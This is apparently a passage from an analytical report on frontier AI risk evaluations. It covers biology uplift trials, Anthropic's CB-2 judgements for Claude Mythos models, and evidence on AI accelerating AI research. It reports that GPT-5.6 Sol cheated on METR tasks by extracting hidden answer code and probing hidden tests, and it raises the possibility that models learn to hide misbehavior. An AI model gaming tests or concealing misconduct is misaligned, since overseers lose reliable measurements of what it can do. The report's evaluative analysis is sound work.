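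OpenAI had less direct evidence than Anthropic. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), published the same month, compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI relied on question sets and expert opinion. On 350 unpublished virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier OpenAI models, all of which beat the human average of 40%. On questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any earlier model but below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. SecureBio's testers found it about as good as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, except on tasks that involved finding and combining many sources. It got four of ten such questions right, whereas o3 averaged 1.5.

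Seven outside experts then spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They saw substantial potential for uplift, mainly for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. This is weak evidence for a threshold about novices, partly because no novices took part and the experts were guessing how other people would do.

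OpenAI's main argument was that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, so the small gains from each new model would eventually add up to cross it. The argument is sound, because a company that compares each model only with the last one may never see a change large enough to act on. But it also makes it unclear why OpenAI had not also rated o3 "High".

Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such safeguards. These include refusals, automatic flagging and expert review of suspicious requests. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary rating in August.

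Outsiders should not count the two companies' decisions as two independent warnings. SecureBio wrote the VCT, helped write Anthropic's long virology tasks and carried out part of OpenAI's assessment. If its questions overstate how much a model helps people in a laboratory, the error affects both companies' assessments.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Neither company had evidence from people doing the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provided some. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From late June to late August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where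 they worked alone on five tasks. The tasks were a harmless stand-in for the skills needed to produce a virus. Staff gave participants goals and safety training but no instructions.

The LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in LLM use before the random assignment. The researchers blocked AI tools on the other group's devices, and only four people in that group later reported occasional use. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the developers, was one of the funders. It advised on the design but had no authority over it.

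The main outcome, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). No single task showed a statistically significant difference either. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the LLM group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, that gap was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. This comparison is less reliable because the LLMs may have affected who kept attending after the random assignment.

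People with LLMs also tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate successes would be, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has also passed the earlier ones.

### What nine completions can exclude

The trial had only nine completions, so it could exclude a very large effect but not a moderate one. The completion rate in the LLM group was 0.79 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In percentage points, the interval runs from roughly 10 points lower to 7 points higher. That range excludes both the rise from 18.8% to 40.4% that the researchers had planned for and the rise from 12% to 27% that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted in a companion survey. It does not exclude a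 doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The nine completions can also be turned into likelihood ratios. Suppose access to LLMs multiplies a person's chance of completing the sequence by k. The chance that any one completion comes from the LLM group is then

77k / (77k + 76)

The chance that any one of the nine would come from the LLM group is about one half with k = 1 and 84% with k = 5. The binomial formula then gives the chance that exactly four of the nine would come from that group.

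| Multiple of the completion rate (k) | Chance of four out of nine | Likelihood ratio against no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.41 |
| 2.8 | 4.5% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 |

The result is therefore strong evidence against a fivefold effect but weak evidence against a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. A trial would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as this one had, to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

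Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. It estimated that LLM access would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial to test than as a finding. It also can't be compounded across a sequence of tasks, since the same model estimated an effect of 1.32 on the whole core sequence.

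### Why the screen and the laboratory disagree

One explanation is that tests on a screen overstate how much models help people. Hong and colleagues favour this explanation, but also give the case against it. They point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. The models often got details wrong in one of the core tasks. People with LLMs submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements that text can't easily convey. Between the second week and the eighth, LLM users came to rate the models as less helpful, while people without LLMs became more convinced that they were missing out.

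The study by Zhang and colleagues is a useful comparison because its participants used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for a few of them, Claude Opus 4. This computer-based study, mentioned earlier, found a roughly fourfold gain in accuracy. Novices with LLMs outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better still, so some of the gain may have come from novices passing on a model's answer, which is harder to do in laboratory work. The age of the models cannot explain why the effect was about fourfold on a computer and perhaps 1.4-fold in a laboratory. However, the studies used different measures, and only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests in Zhang and colleagues' study.

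Their conclusion is more worrying than that of Hong and colleagues: a growing number of people could get enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse. Both conclusions can be true. If lack of knowledge stops some would-be attackers and lack of manual skill stops others, LLMs could give many people the knowledge they need while most of them still lack the skill. Experts disagree about how much of an obstacle the lack of manual skill is. Anthropic's system card reports that some of the experts it consulted thought the importance of manual skill was overstated. The trial gives this view some support, since more than half of the people without LLMs taught themselves cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard.

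The rival explanation is that the laboratory trial was too small, and its models too old, to offer reassurance about current ones. Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered and warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, because newer models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. Two in five participants in the LLM group never uploaded a photograph of their work, which more practised users might have done routinely. But heavier users did no better at cell culture, so practice alone may not be enough to improve results.

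The first explanation is stronger for mid-2025 models because the fourfold gain and the laboratory result came from the same generation of models. The second matters more for decisions about models released since then.

A larger trial from 2026 has not settled the question, because its participants only wrote plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published in July by researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, reports on 527 non-experts who planned attacks with an unreleased model, with ordinary internet search, or with search first and the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The biology part had 139 participants, several times as many as Anthropic's trial, and found no material uplift. Only the radiological part found material uplift, and Amazon retrained the model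 and tested it again before wider release.

The difference from Anthropic's result is hard to explain. Amazon required an improvement of at least 10% of the scoring range, which the 38-point gain with Claude Opus 4 would easily have met. It also required the improvement to be statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks. The two companies also used different models, scenarios and graders. Both tested planning, and nobody carried out any of the plans.

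### Whether precaution was justified

Hong and colleagues' trial began a month after Anthropic's decision and was still running when OpenAI made its own, so neither company can be faulted for deciding without its results. Both had evidence that their models answered experts' questions well and that specialists saw more risk than before, but little or no evidence about what novices could do.

Both companies released their models, and the choice was about which safeguards to add rather than whether to delay. If leaving out needed safeguards is 100 times as bad as adding needless ones, then under the release rule given earlier, a company should add them whenever the odds that the model is over the threshold exceed 1 to 100. Someone who put that probability at 10% for Claude Opus 4 would have needed evidence that cut the odds about elevenfold to justify leaving the safeguards off. An uplift of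 2.53 against a limit of 2.8, measured in groups of ten at most, was too weak to lower the odds that much.

Even if they prove unnecessary, Anthropic's classifiers use extra computing power and block some legitimate requests, which affects biologists most. But the company exempts some organisations it has vetted, and it can loosen or remove a classifier later, whereas it could not undo an attack. The ordinary safeguards of the time were also a poor fallback, since 89.6% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite them. On this evidence both companies were right to act, though OpenAI had weaker grounds and its decision depended more on the fact that unnecessary safeguards would do little harm.

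The same reasoning would not have justified withholding either model, because that would have deprived users of far more. A precautionary rating is also not evidence of danger. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" but expressly declined to claim that it could help a novice make a weapon.

If a company adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out danger, it also needs a way to clear a model, or the safeguards will stay on regardless of the evidence. The laboratory trial shows how hard that could be. Suppose a dangerous model multiplies completions by 2.8 and an acceptable one has no effect. The trial's result then cuts a 10% probability of danger to about 2%. A company that considers missing safeguards 100 times as bad as needless ones should still keep them, while one that considers them 10 times as bad could remove them. These conclusions apply only to models from mid-2025. Clearing a current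 model would take a new trial with several times as many people, and the developer would have to plan it well before release to get the result while the model is still in use.

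## How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1 on novel weapons

Anthropic's higher biological threshold, called CB-2, concerns chemical and biological weapons that do not yet exist. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use it to develop and deploy such a weapon from start to finish, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Even a much larger trial with novices would not test this threshold. There are too few specialists to run a large trial with them instead, and nobody can responsibly build the designs to see whether they work.

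On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the general public and blocks much work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an "evaluation portfolio" of expert red-teaming, a tabletop exercise and automated tests. The company treated the model as over the lower threshold, CB-1, which covers known weapons. It determined, "with some uncertainty", that the model did not cross the higher threshold, CB-2, which covers novel weapons.

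### New wording for the threshold

Anthropic had recently changed what CB-2 means. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop novel weapons. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the company's policy changes since its previous risk report.

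Anthropic was already using the new wording in June, when it assessed the previous model, Claude Mythos 5. It concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on a new biological weapon and materially increase their chances of success. That is hard to distinguish from significant help, so Mythos 5 would probably have crossed CB-2 under the old wording.

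The change is defensible. Any good research assistant significantly helps experts, and the company could not use a threshold that every strong model crosses to decide which models need special treatment. But a finding of "not crossed" is less reassuring than before, because a model can give a weapons team a great deal of help and still fall below the threshold.

### What the experts' ratings can show

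Anthropic asked specialists in biological and chemical defence, virology and biosecurity to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate the results. They generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards, along with web search and research tools. They scored feasibility from 0 to 3 and uplift from 0 to 4. On the uplift scale, 0 means nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 2 means help that saves an expert meaningful time, and 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. A 4, the score closest to CB-2, means insights that few experts could provide.

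The biology experts gave a median uplift score of 2, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower. Of the three chemistry experts, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and one gave it a score of 0. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet rated any model at the level of a world-leading specialist.

With so few experts, the absence of a 4 is weak evidence. For three chemistry experts, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 63% on the share of such experts who would give a 4. If ten experts had all scored the model below 4, the limit would be 26%. The chemistry scores also differ so much that they may reflect the experts' standards, or how they used the model, as much as the model itself.

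A larger panel would not solve the problem alone, because nobody knows how readily experts would give a 4 to a model that deserved it. If each expert would do so half the time, and would wrongly give a 4 to a lesser model one time in 20, ten independent ratings without a 4 would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.002. That would be very strong evidence that the model is below the line. If experts would give a deserving model a 4 only one time in ten, perhaps because a few obvious errors put them off, the ratio would rise to 0.58. Anthropic could measure how often experts give a deserved 4 by using a positive control, in which they rate advice from a world-leading specialist, mixed in with the model's answers and presented in the same form.

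Another weakness of the feasibility scores is that the experts who found the scenarios largely feasible had guided the model in producing them, so they were grading the joint result. Anthropic's STEM Fellows, who had less relevant experience and were joining the red-teaming for the first time, got less out of the model with similar instructions. It contributed substantially to their designs, but reviewers found the plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows said they had to draw on their own expertise to ask useful questions.

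### The tabletop exercise

The tabletop exercise came closest to testing whether the model could replace a specialist. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired five PhD biologists with five experts in using LLMs. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. If the model could replace specialist knowledge, the generalists should have done about as well as the specialists.

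The specialist teams scored only marginally higher overall than the generalist teams, and the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and had the highest score for innovation. Frontier Design Group and Anthropic both concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, though specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed small technical problems, such as a trade-off that the model had not mentioned.

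The June exercise had looked more alarming. Two of the three generalist teams using Mythos 5 outscored all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, even though two of the specialists were world-leading experts. Anthropic called this the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single evaluation. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

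Both exercises were too small to establish much about the gap between specialists and generalists. If background made no difference, generalist teams would still take the top two of six places 20% of the time. In September, even the best possible result for the specialists, with both ahead of all three generalists, would have happened by chance 10% of the time. The specialists also did relatively better with Mythos 5.1 than with Mythos 5, although Anthropic considers the newer model slightly more capable. Chance or the different mix of specialists could easily explain the difference.

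Finding no difference between generalists and specialists is evidence of danger here, so a small exercise is likely to raise a false alarm by missing a real advantage for specialists. Both groups also had the model. The exercise cannot show how large the gap was to begin with because no generalists worked without the model. It also had no specialists working without the model, so it cannot show whether a generalist with the model matches the person a weapons team would otherwise have to hire. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but their guesses are a poor substitute for a control group.

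The June portfolio included one trial that compared seven PhD chemists using Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet, and Anthropic reported significant uplift. The September card gives no separate results from a trial of this kind, so its human evidence doesn't directly measure how much difference Mythos 5.1 made.

### The automated tests

Dyno Therapeutics, which designs gene therapies, supplied two unpublished tests. In one, the model received measurements of RNA sequences without being told what they measured. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. In the other test, the model had to predict which altered shells of a harmless virus, used to deliver gene therapies, would assemble correctly.

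Anthropic set a "notable capability" bar for each test. To meet it on the RNA challenge, the model's average attempt had to beat 75% of the human participants. A second, higher bar was the best human result. The table compares the two Mythos models, using the updated Virology Capabilities Test for both.

| Test | Bar for notable capability | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA design | 75th percentile of 57 people | Above | Above |
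| RNA prediction | 75th percentile of 57 people | Above the 90th percentile | Above the 90th percentile |
| Virus-shell prediction | A standard protein model | Above | Above |
| Two long virology tasks | 0.80 on each | 0.77 and 0.91 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Getting past DNA-order screening | All 10 pathogens by at least one method | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

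Only the first two rows of tests, on RNA, compare the model with people on a task relevant to novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers in the American job market on that task. One of its eight attempts made better predictions than the best human participant. Anthropic calls this ability necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences. The task also covers only a few hours' work on a problem with a clear score, whereas a weapons programme would involve many steps that have no such score.

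The scores may also understate what the model can do. People had up to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a million tokens of output from the next version cost $40. Two to three hours of a specialist's time would cost $400 to $600 at $200 an hour. A well-funded team would spend more than $40 on the model if that improved the result.

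Anthropic tried a larger budget of 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens, and also gave Mythos 5.1 eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Because Anthropic made both changes at once, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Running the original challenge at several budgets, without the reports, would show whether the scores had levelled off.

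The test of DNA-order screening supports the opposite conclusion, but it deserves little weight. Companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences, and the test measures whether a model can get a pathogen's sequences past those checks. Anthropic plans to drop the test because its automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and accept some that would not. The company also made the test's "high concern" level harder to reach. In June, a model had to evade every screening method for at least one pathogen, but by September it had to satisfy every criterion for all ten.

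### How judgement replaced scores

Test scores played a larger part in these decisions in 2025. Anthropic set numerical warning thresholds for most of Claude Opus 4's biological tests, and Epoch AI calculated that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under its ASL-3 safeguards in February 2026, it still cited the model's test results.

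Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. *Section 2*, an online summary of its chapter on catastrophic risk, explains that the model saturated many of the concrete tests, so the conclusions involved judgement. Anthropic had revised its policy that February to put less emphasis on thresholds that tests could rule in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk.

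The remaining scores were becoming hard to interpret. On the first of the two long virology tasks, Opus 4.7 scored 0.82, Mythos Preview 0.81 and Mythos 5 0.77. Anthropic attributed the fall to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earned marks, and did not think the model had become less capable. If shorter answers can put a stronger model below the warning line, a gain of a few points is also weak evidence of danger.

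In June the company also said it discounted high scores because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-specified tests, and because getting good science out of them takes scientific knowledge, skill with LLMs and often several attempts. Both points are plausible, and the laboratory trial with novices is consistent with them. But they mean that passing an automated test no longer counts for much, while failing one could still clear a model. Mythos 5.1 passed nearly all the tests, so they could not clear it, and the decision depended on how people judged its work.

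### From mixed results to "not crossed"

Anthropic based its determination on four weaknesses. Experts and generalists found that the model rarely offered new ideas and kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. It showed poor strategic judgement, accepting the user's framing, presenting optimistic plans and missing how errors would build up over a long project. It sometimes misreported the findings of real papers. It also stated guesses too confidently and produced plans that ignored limits on staff or laboratory space.

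Anthropic reasons that a model would need all of these abilities to replace a specialist, so high scores in some cannot make up for a serious failure in another. This also explains how Anthropic could describe Mythos 5 as "near the border" in June, report modest gains in September and still conclude that the new model was below the threshold. In its view, the gains had not come in the areas that had kept Mythos 5 below it.

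Whether this argument succeeds depends on who is using the model. Red-teamers found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. A novice would struggle to challenge it, but CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which could employ trained biologists and LLM experts even if it could not recruit a world-leading specialist. The generalists in the tabletop exercise were roughly this kind of team, and they did almost as well as the specialists despite the model's faults.

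The exercise doesn't refute Anthropic's conclusion, because a two-day written plan requires much less than a weapons programme lasting months or years. A mistake that graders overlook on paper could ruin later work in a laboratory. Published research may also have supplied more of what the participants needed, because they were working on crop protection. Still, the result shifts the disagreement from whether the model makes mistakes to whether a competent team could catch enough of them. Anthropic says that better prompting and tools partly fix the problems, but that the shortage of ideas remains even with persistent effort.

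The red-teamers used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that this version had these weaknesses in a somewhat worse form than the final model. Anthropic says it observed similar weaknesses in the final model too, but that the difference modestly reduces its confidence.

The published evidence still favours the conclusion that the model has not crossed the CB-2 threshold. People with different backgrounds reported the same failures, and the experts who had tested both biology models saw no improvement. Those findings are much stronger evidence than the lack of a 4 from a small panel. But they suggest only that the model is probably below the threshold, and fall well short of ruling out CB-2 in the way Anthropic had tried to rule out the lower threshold for earlier models.

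### Safeguards without the label

Anthropic added protections without waiting for a model to cross CB-2. In June it judged that Mythos 5 might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, so it gave Fable 5 new classifiers that blocked advanced biological research. Blocked users got an answer from a less capable Opus model, and vetted researchers could apply for fuller access. Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.1, even though in July it had applied narrower restrictions to Claude Opus 5, which it also placed between CB-1 and CB-2.

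This was a sensible response to uncertainty, because safeguards can be justified even for a model judged to be below the threshold. Suppose the evidence leaves a 5% chance that Mythos 5.1 has crossed it. At the loss ratio of 100 used earlier for Claude Opus 4, that chance is enough to justify the safeguards.

The safeguards hindered legitimate biologists, so Anthropic tried to reduce the number of requests they blocked. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are equally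 robust, but the fall in blocks does not itself show how many dangerous requests get through.

Classifiers also offer no protection once someone has stolen the model's weights. In June, Anthropic said that if a sophisticated, well-resourced state made a determined attempt to gain access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by theft, it could have a significant chance of succeeding. Anthropic did not believe such states were prioritising this. The expanded safeguards therefore reduce the harm from a wrong determination but do not remove it.

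Deployment soon produced evidence that people with relevant training want Claude's help with weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples" involving state-sponsored developers. These cases increase the expected harm from misjudging whether Claude could replace a specialist, though they do not establish that it could.

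### Outside checks and the next model

Outsiders took part in the September evaluation, but Anthropic made the determination. Dyno graded the RNA task and Frontier Design Group ran the tabletop exercise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 on AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's assessment. The card reports no comparable outside assessment of the whole CB-2 case, where more of the evidence comes from private conversations and individual judgement.

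Such a review would not require a new trial. In a report on one of Anthropic's risk reports, SecureBio described how an assessor could work from the unpublished data behind a determination and ask the company follow-up questions. A reviewer could then read the transcripts, check whether the model's mistakes were as serious as Anthropic says, and see how much the experts disagreed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web noted in August that the trust had not asked for one. Because SecureBio wrote some of the tests, a second reviewer would also be useful.

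When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. Its new exercises had 16 participants in each of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the card's finding that 13 participants in the first and 14 in the second thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. A team of specialists wrote the best report on the bacterial viruses, but no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

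Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, and that the work done with Claude Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4, which suggests progress. The estimate for Mythos 5 in June was 72.5 days, but for a different task. The number of days saved depends heavily on the task, so the drop from 72.5 to 15 does not mean that the newer model was five times less useful. Anthropic can use the measure to compare models only if it keeps the task and the graders' standards the same.

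thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below CB-2 but asked what higher number would have put it above the line, and doubted that the method would reveal a sudden advance in time. Anthropic could answer by fixing a result in advance. For example, it could decide to treat a model as over the threshold if generalists using it matched specialists working without it on several unfamiliar tasks, with enough teams to detect a meaningful gap. World-leading specialists would still be scarce, but each could complete several harmless tasks over a few months, and the company could use their results again for every later model.

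## Whether AI has doubled the pace of AI research

Anthropic has a numerical test for whether AI is automating AI research, but none for whether a model could help create novel weapons. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated research. One is substitution, where its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of automated research. In practice, the company looks for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

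AI could speed up top research teams so much that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. On 1 September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the threshold. On 5 November, after eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

For AI to have doubled the pace of AI research, models must be able to do research tasks, including long ones, and must make the people who use them faster. The extra work must also lead to better models, and other causes, such as more computing power, must not explain the improvement. Public benchmarks and held-out tasks test what the models can do, experiments with developers test whether people work faster, and records from real use show what people produce with the models. Red-teaming matters least here, and its nearest equivalent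 is Anthropic's search through its staff's work for cases where Claude failed.

### Coding benchmarks with faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard public test of coding ability. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves one by changing the code so that a set of tests passes. The best scores rose from about a third of the problems in 2024 to about 80% by early 2026.

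In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit concluding that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, so models at 80% had almost no room left to improve. A score well above 84% would suggest that a model had seen the expected answers.

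Leaks raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two effects may not cancel out. Comparisons between models are more reliable when the fault is in the tests, because every model faces the same ones. Leaks are harder to correct for, since a newer model may have seen more of the answers than an older one.

An audit in July 2026 found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that Anthropic still reports in the Mythos 5.1 card, was broken too. Evaluations designed to stay hard for years also become saturated within months, according to Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that tracks AI progress. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, describes a benchmark that asks a model to reproduce the results of published papers, on which success rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Anthropic concedes in the essay that public benchmarks cannot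 show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

### Time horizons and the scoring of cheating

METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure whether models can do longer pieces of work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. It then estimates how long a task would have to be for the model to succeed half the time. In simplified form, the curve it fits is

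chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, a few results on those tasks can greatly change the estimated horizon, because it is then longer than any task METR has tested. Suppose b is 1 and the longest tasks take 16 hours. A model that succeeds on 40% of them has a horizon of about 11 hours. At 80% the horizon is 64 hours, and at 95% it is about 300 hours.

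This happened in June 2026 when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it packaged exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

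| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Each rule for scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if there had been no shortcut. Counting it as success measures how well the model scores, but a research team gains nothing from a program that only appears to work. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

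METR's usual rule is the most sensible of the three for predicting how useful a model is to researchers, but the least cautious for ruling out a dangerous ability, because it gives the lowest number. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and gave the time horizon little weight.

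METR was also somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had caught and reported incidents, which suggested it would catch worse ones too. METR said it might become more concerned if future models showed far less misbehavior, because they might have learned to hide it. Longer tasks would make horizon estimates more reliable, but the estimates would still be doubtful if METR could no longer detect cheating.

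### Whether developers work faster and produce more

Even a reliable time horizon would only measure what a model can do alone. To test whether AI speeds up people's work, METR ran a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced software developers, randomly allowing AI on some of their tasks and barring it on others. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster.

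The result is out of date because the tools were those of early 2025. It is still useful as a warning about self-reports, since people misjudged even the direction of the tools' effect on work they had just done. That does not mean that present-day users make the same mistake, or that researchers can correct a new survey by subtracting the old error.

METR (2026) returned to the question with newer data, but ran into a selection problem. Some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or held back the tasks they least wanted to do unaided. AI probably helped most on those tasks. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI cuts the time needed for 40 of them by 60% but doesn't speed up the rest. The true saving is 24%. If the developer withholds 20 of those 40 tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 15% on the 80 that remain. Random assignment makes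 the comparison fair only for the tasks in the trial, so it doesn't correct for the ones withheld.

Researchers can use records of developers' output to study AI's effect without asking anyone to give up AI. A study by He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for review. Demirer and colleagues found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, to nearly three times its old level, but raised releases of finished software by only 30%.

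Neither number measures research progress, because developers may split the same work into more pull requests and a single release can contain more improvements than before. The difference between activity and releases still matters for Anthropic's threshold, because a company that counted only code could report a doubling long before its models improved twice as fast.

Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, tried to estimate from Anthropic's code output how much AI helps its researchers. Suppose coding takes half of people's time and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code. A larger increase would mean that AI had also sped up the other work, or that staff were writing more code for each useful result. Code counts alone cannot distinguish between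 these explanations. One objection in the discussion of the post is that a team can now test more ideas more easily without a larger share of them being good.

### Staff surveys and Claude's share of the work

Anthropic has surveyed its own technical staff, who use its newest models before anyone else. In April 2026, they reported an average productivity gain of about fourfold with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with using no AI, but Anthropic estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than twofold. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, by autumn the reported gain with its most capable internal model was about twelvefold, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

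Large personal gains and a modest overall gain are compatible, because better models also depend on computing power and on experiments that take time to run. Let c be the share of the time needed to produce a better model that depends on staff work, and s the factor by which AI speeds up that work. If nothing else changes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − c) + c/s]

| Staff speed-up (s) | c = 50% | c = 70% | c = 90% |
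|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 6 times | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 12 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.7 |

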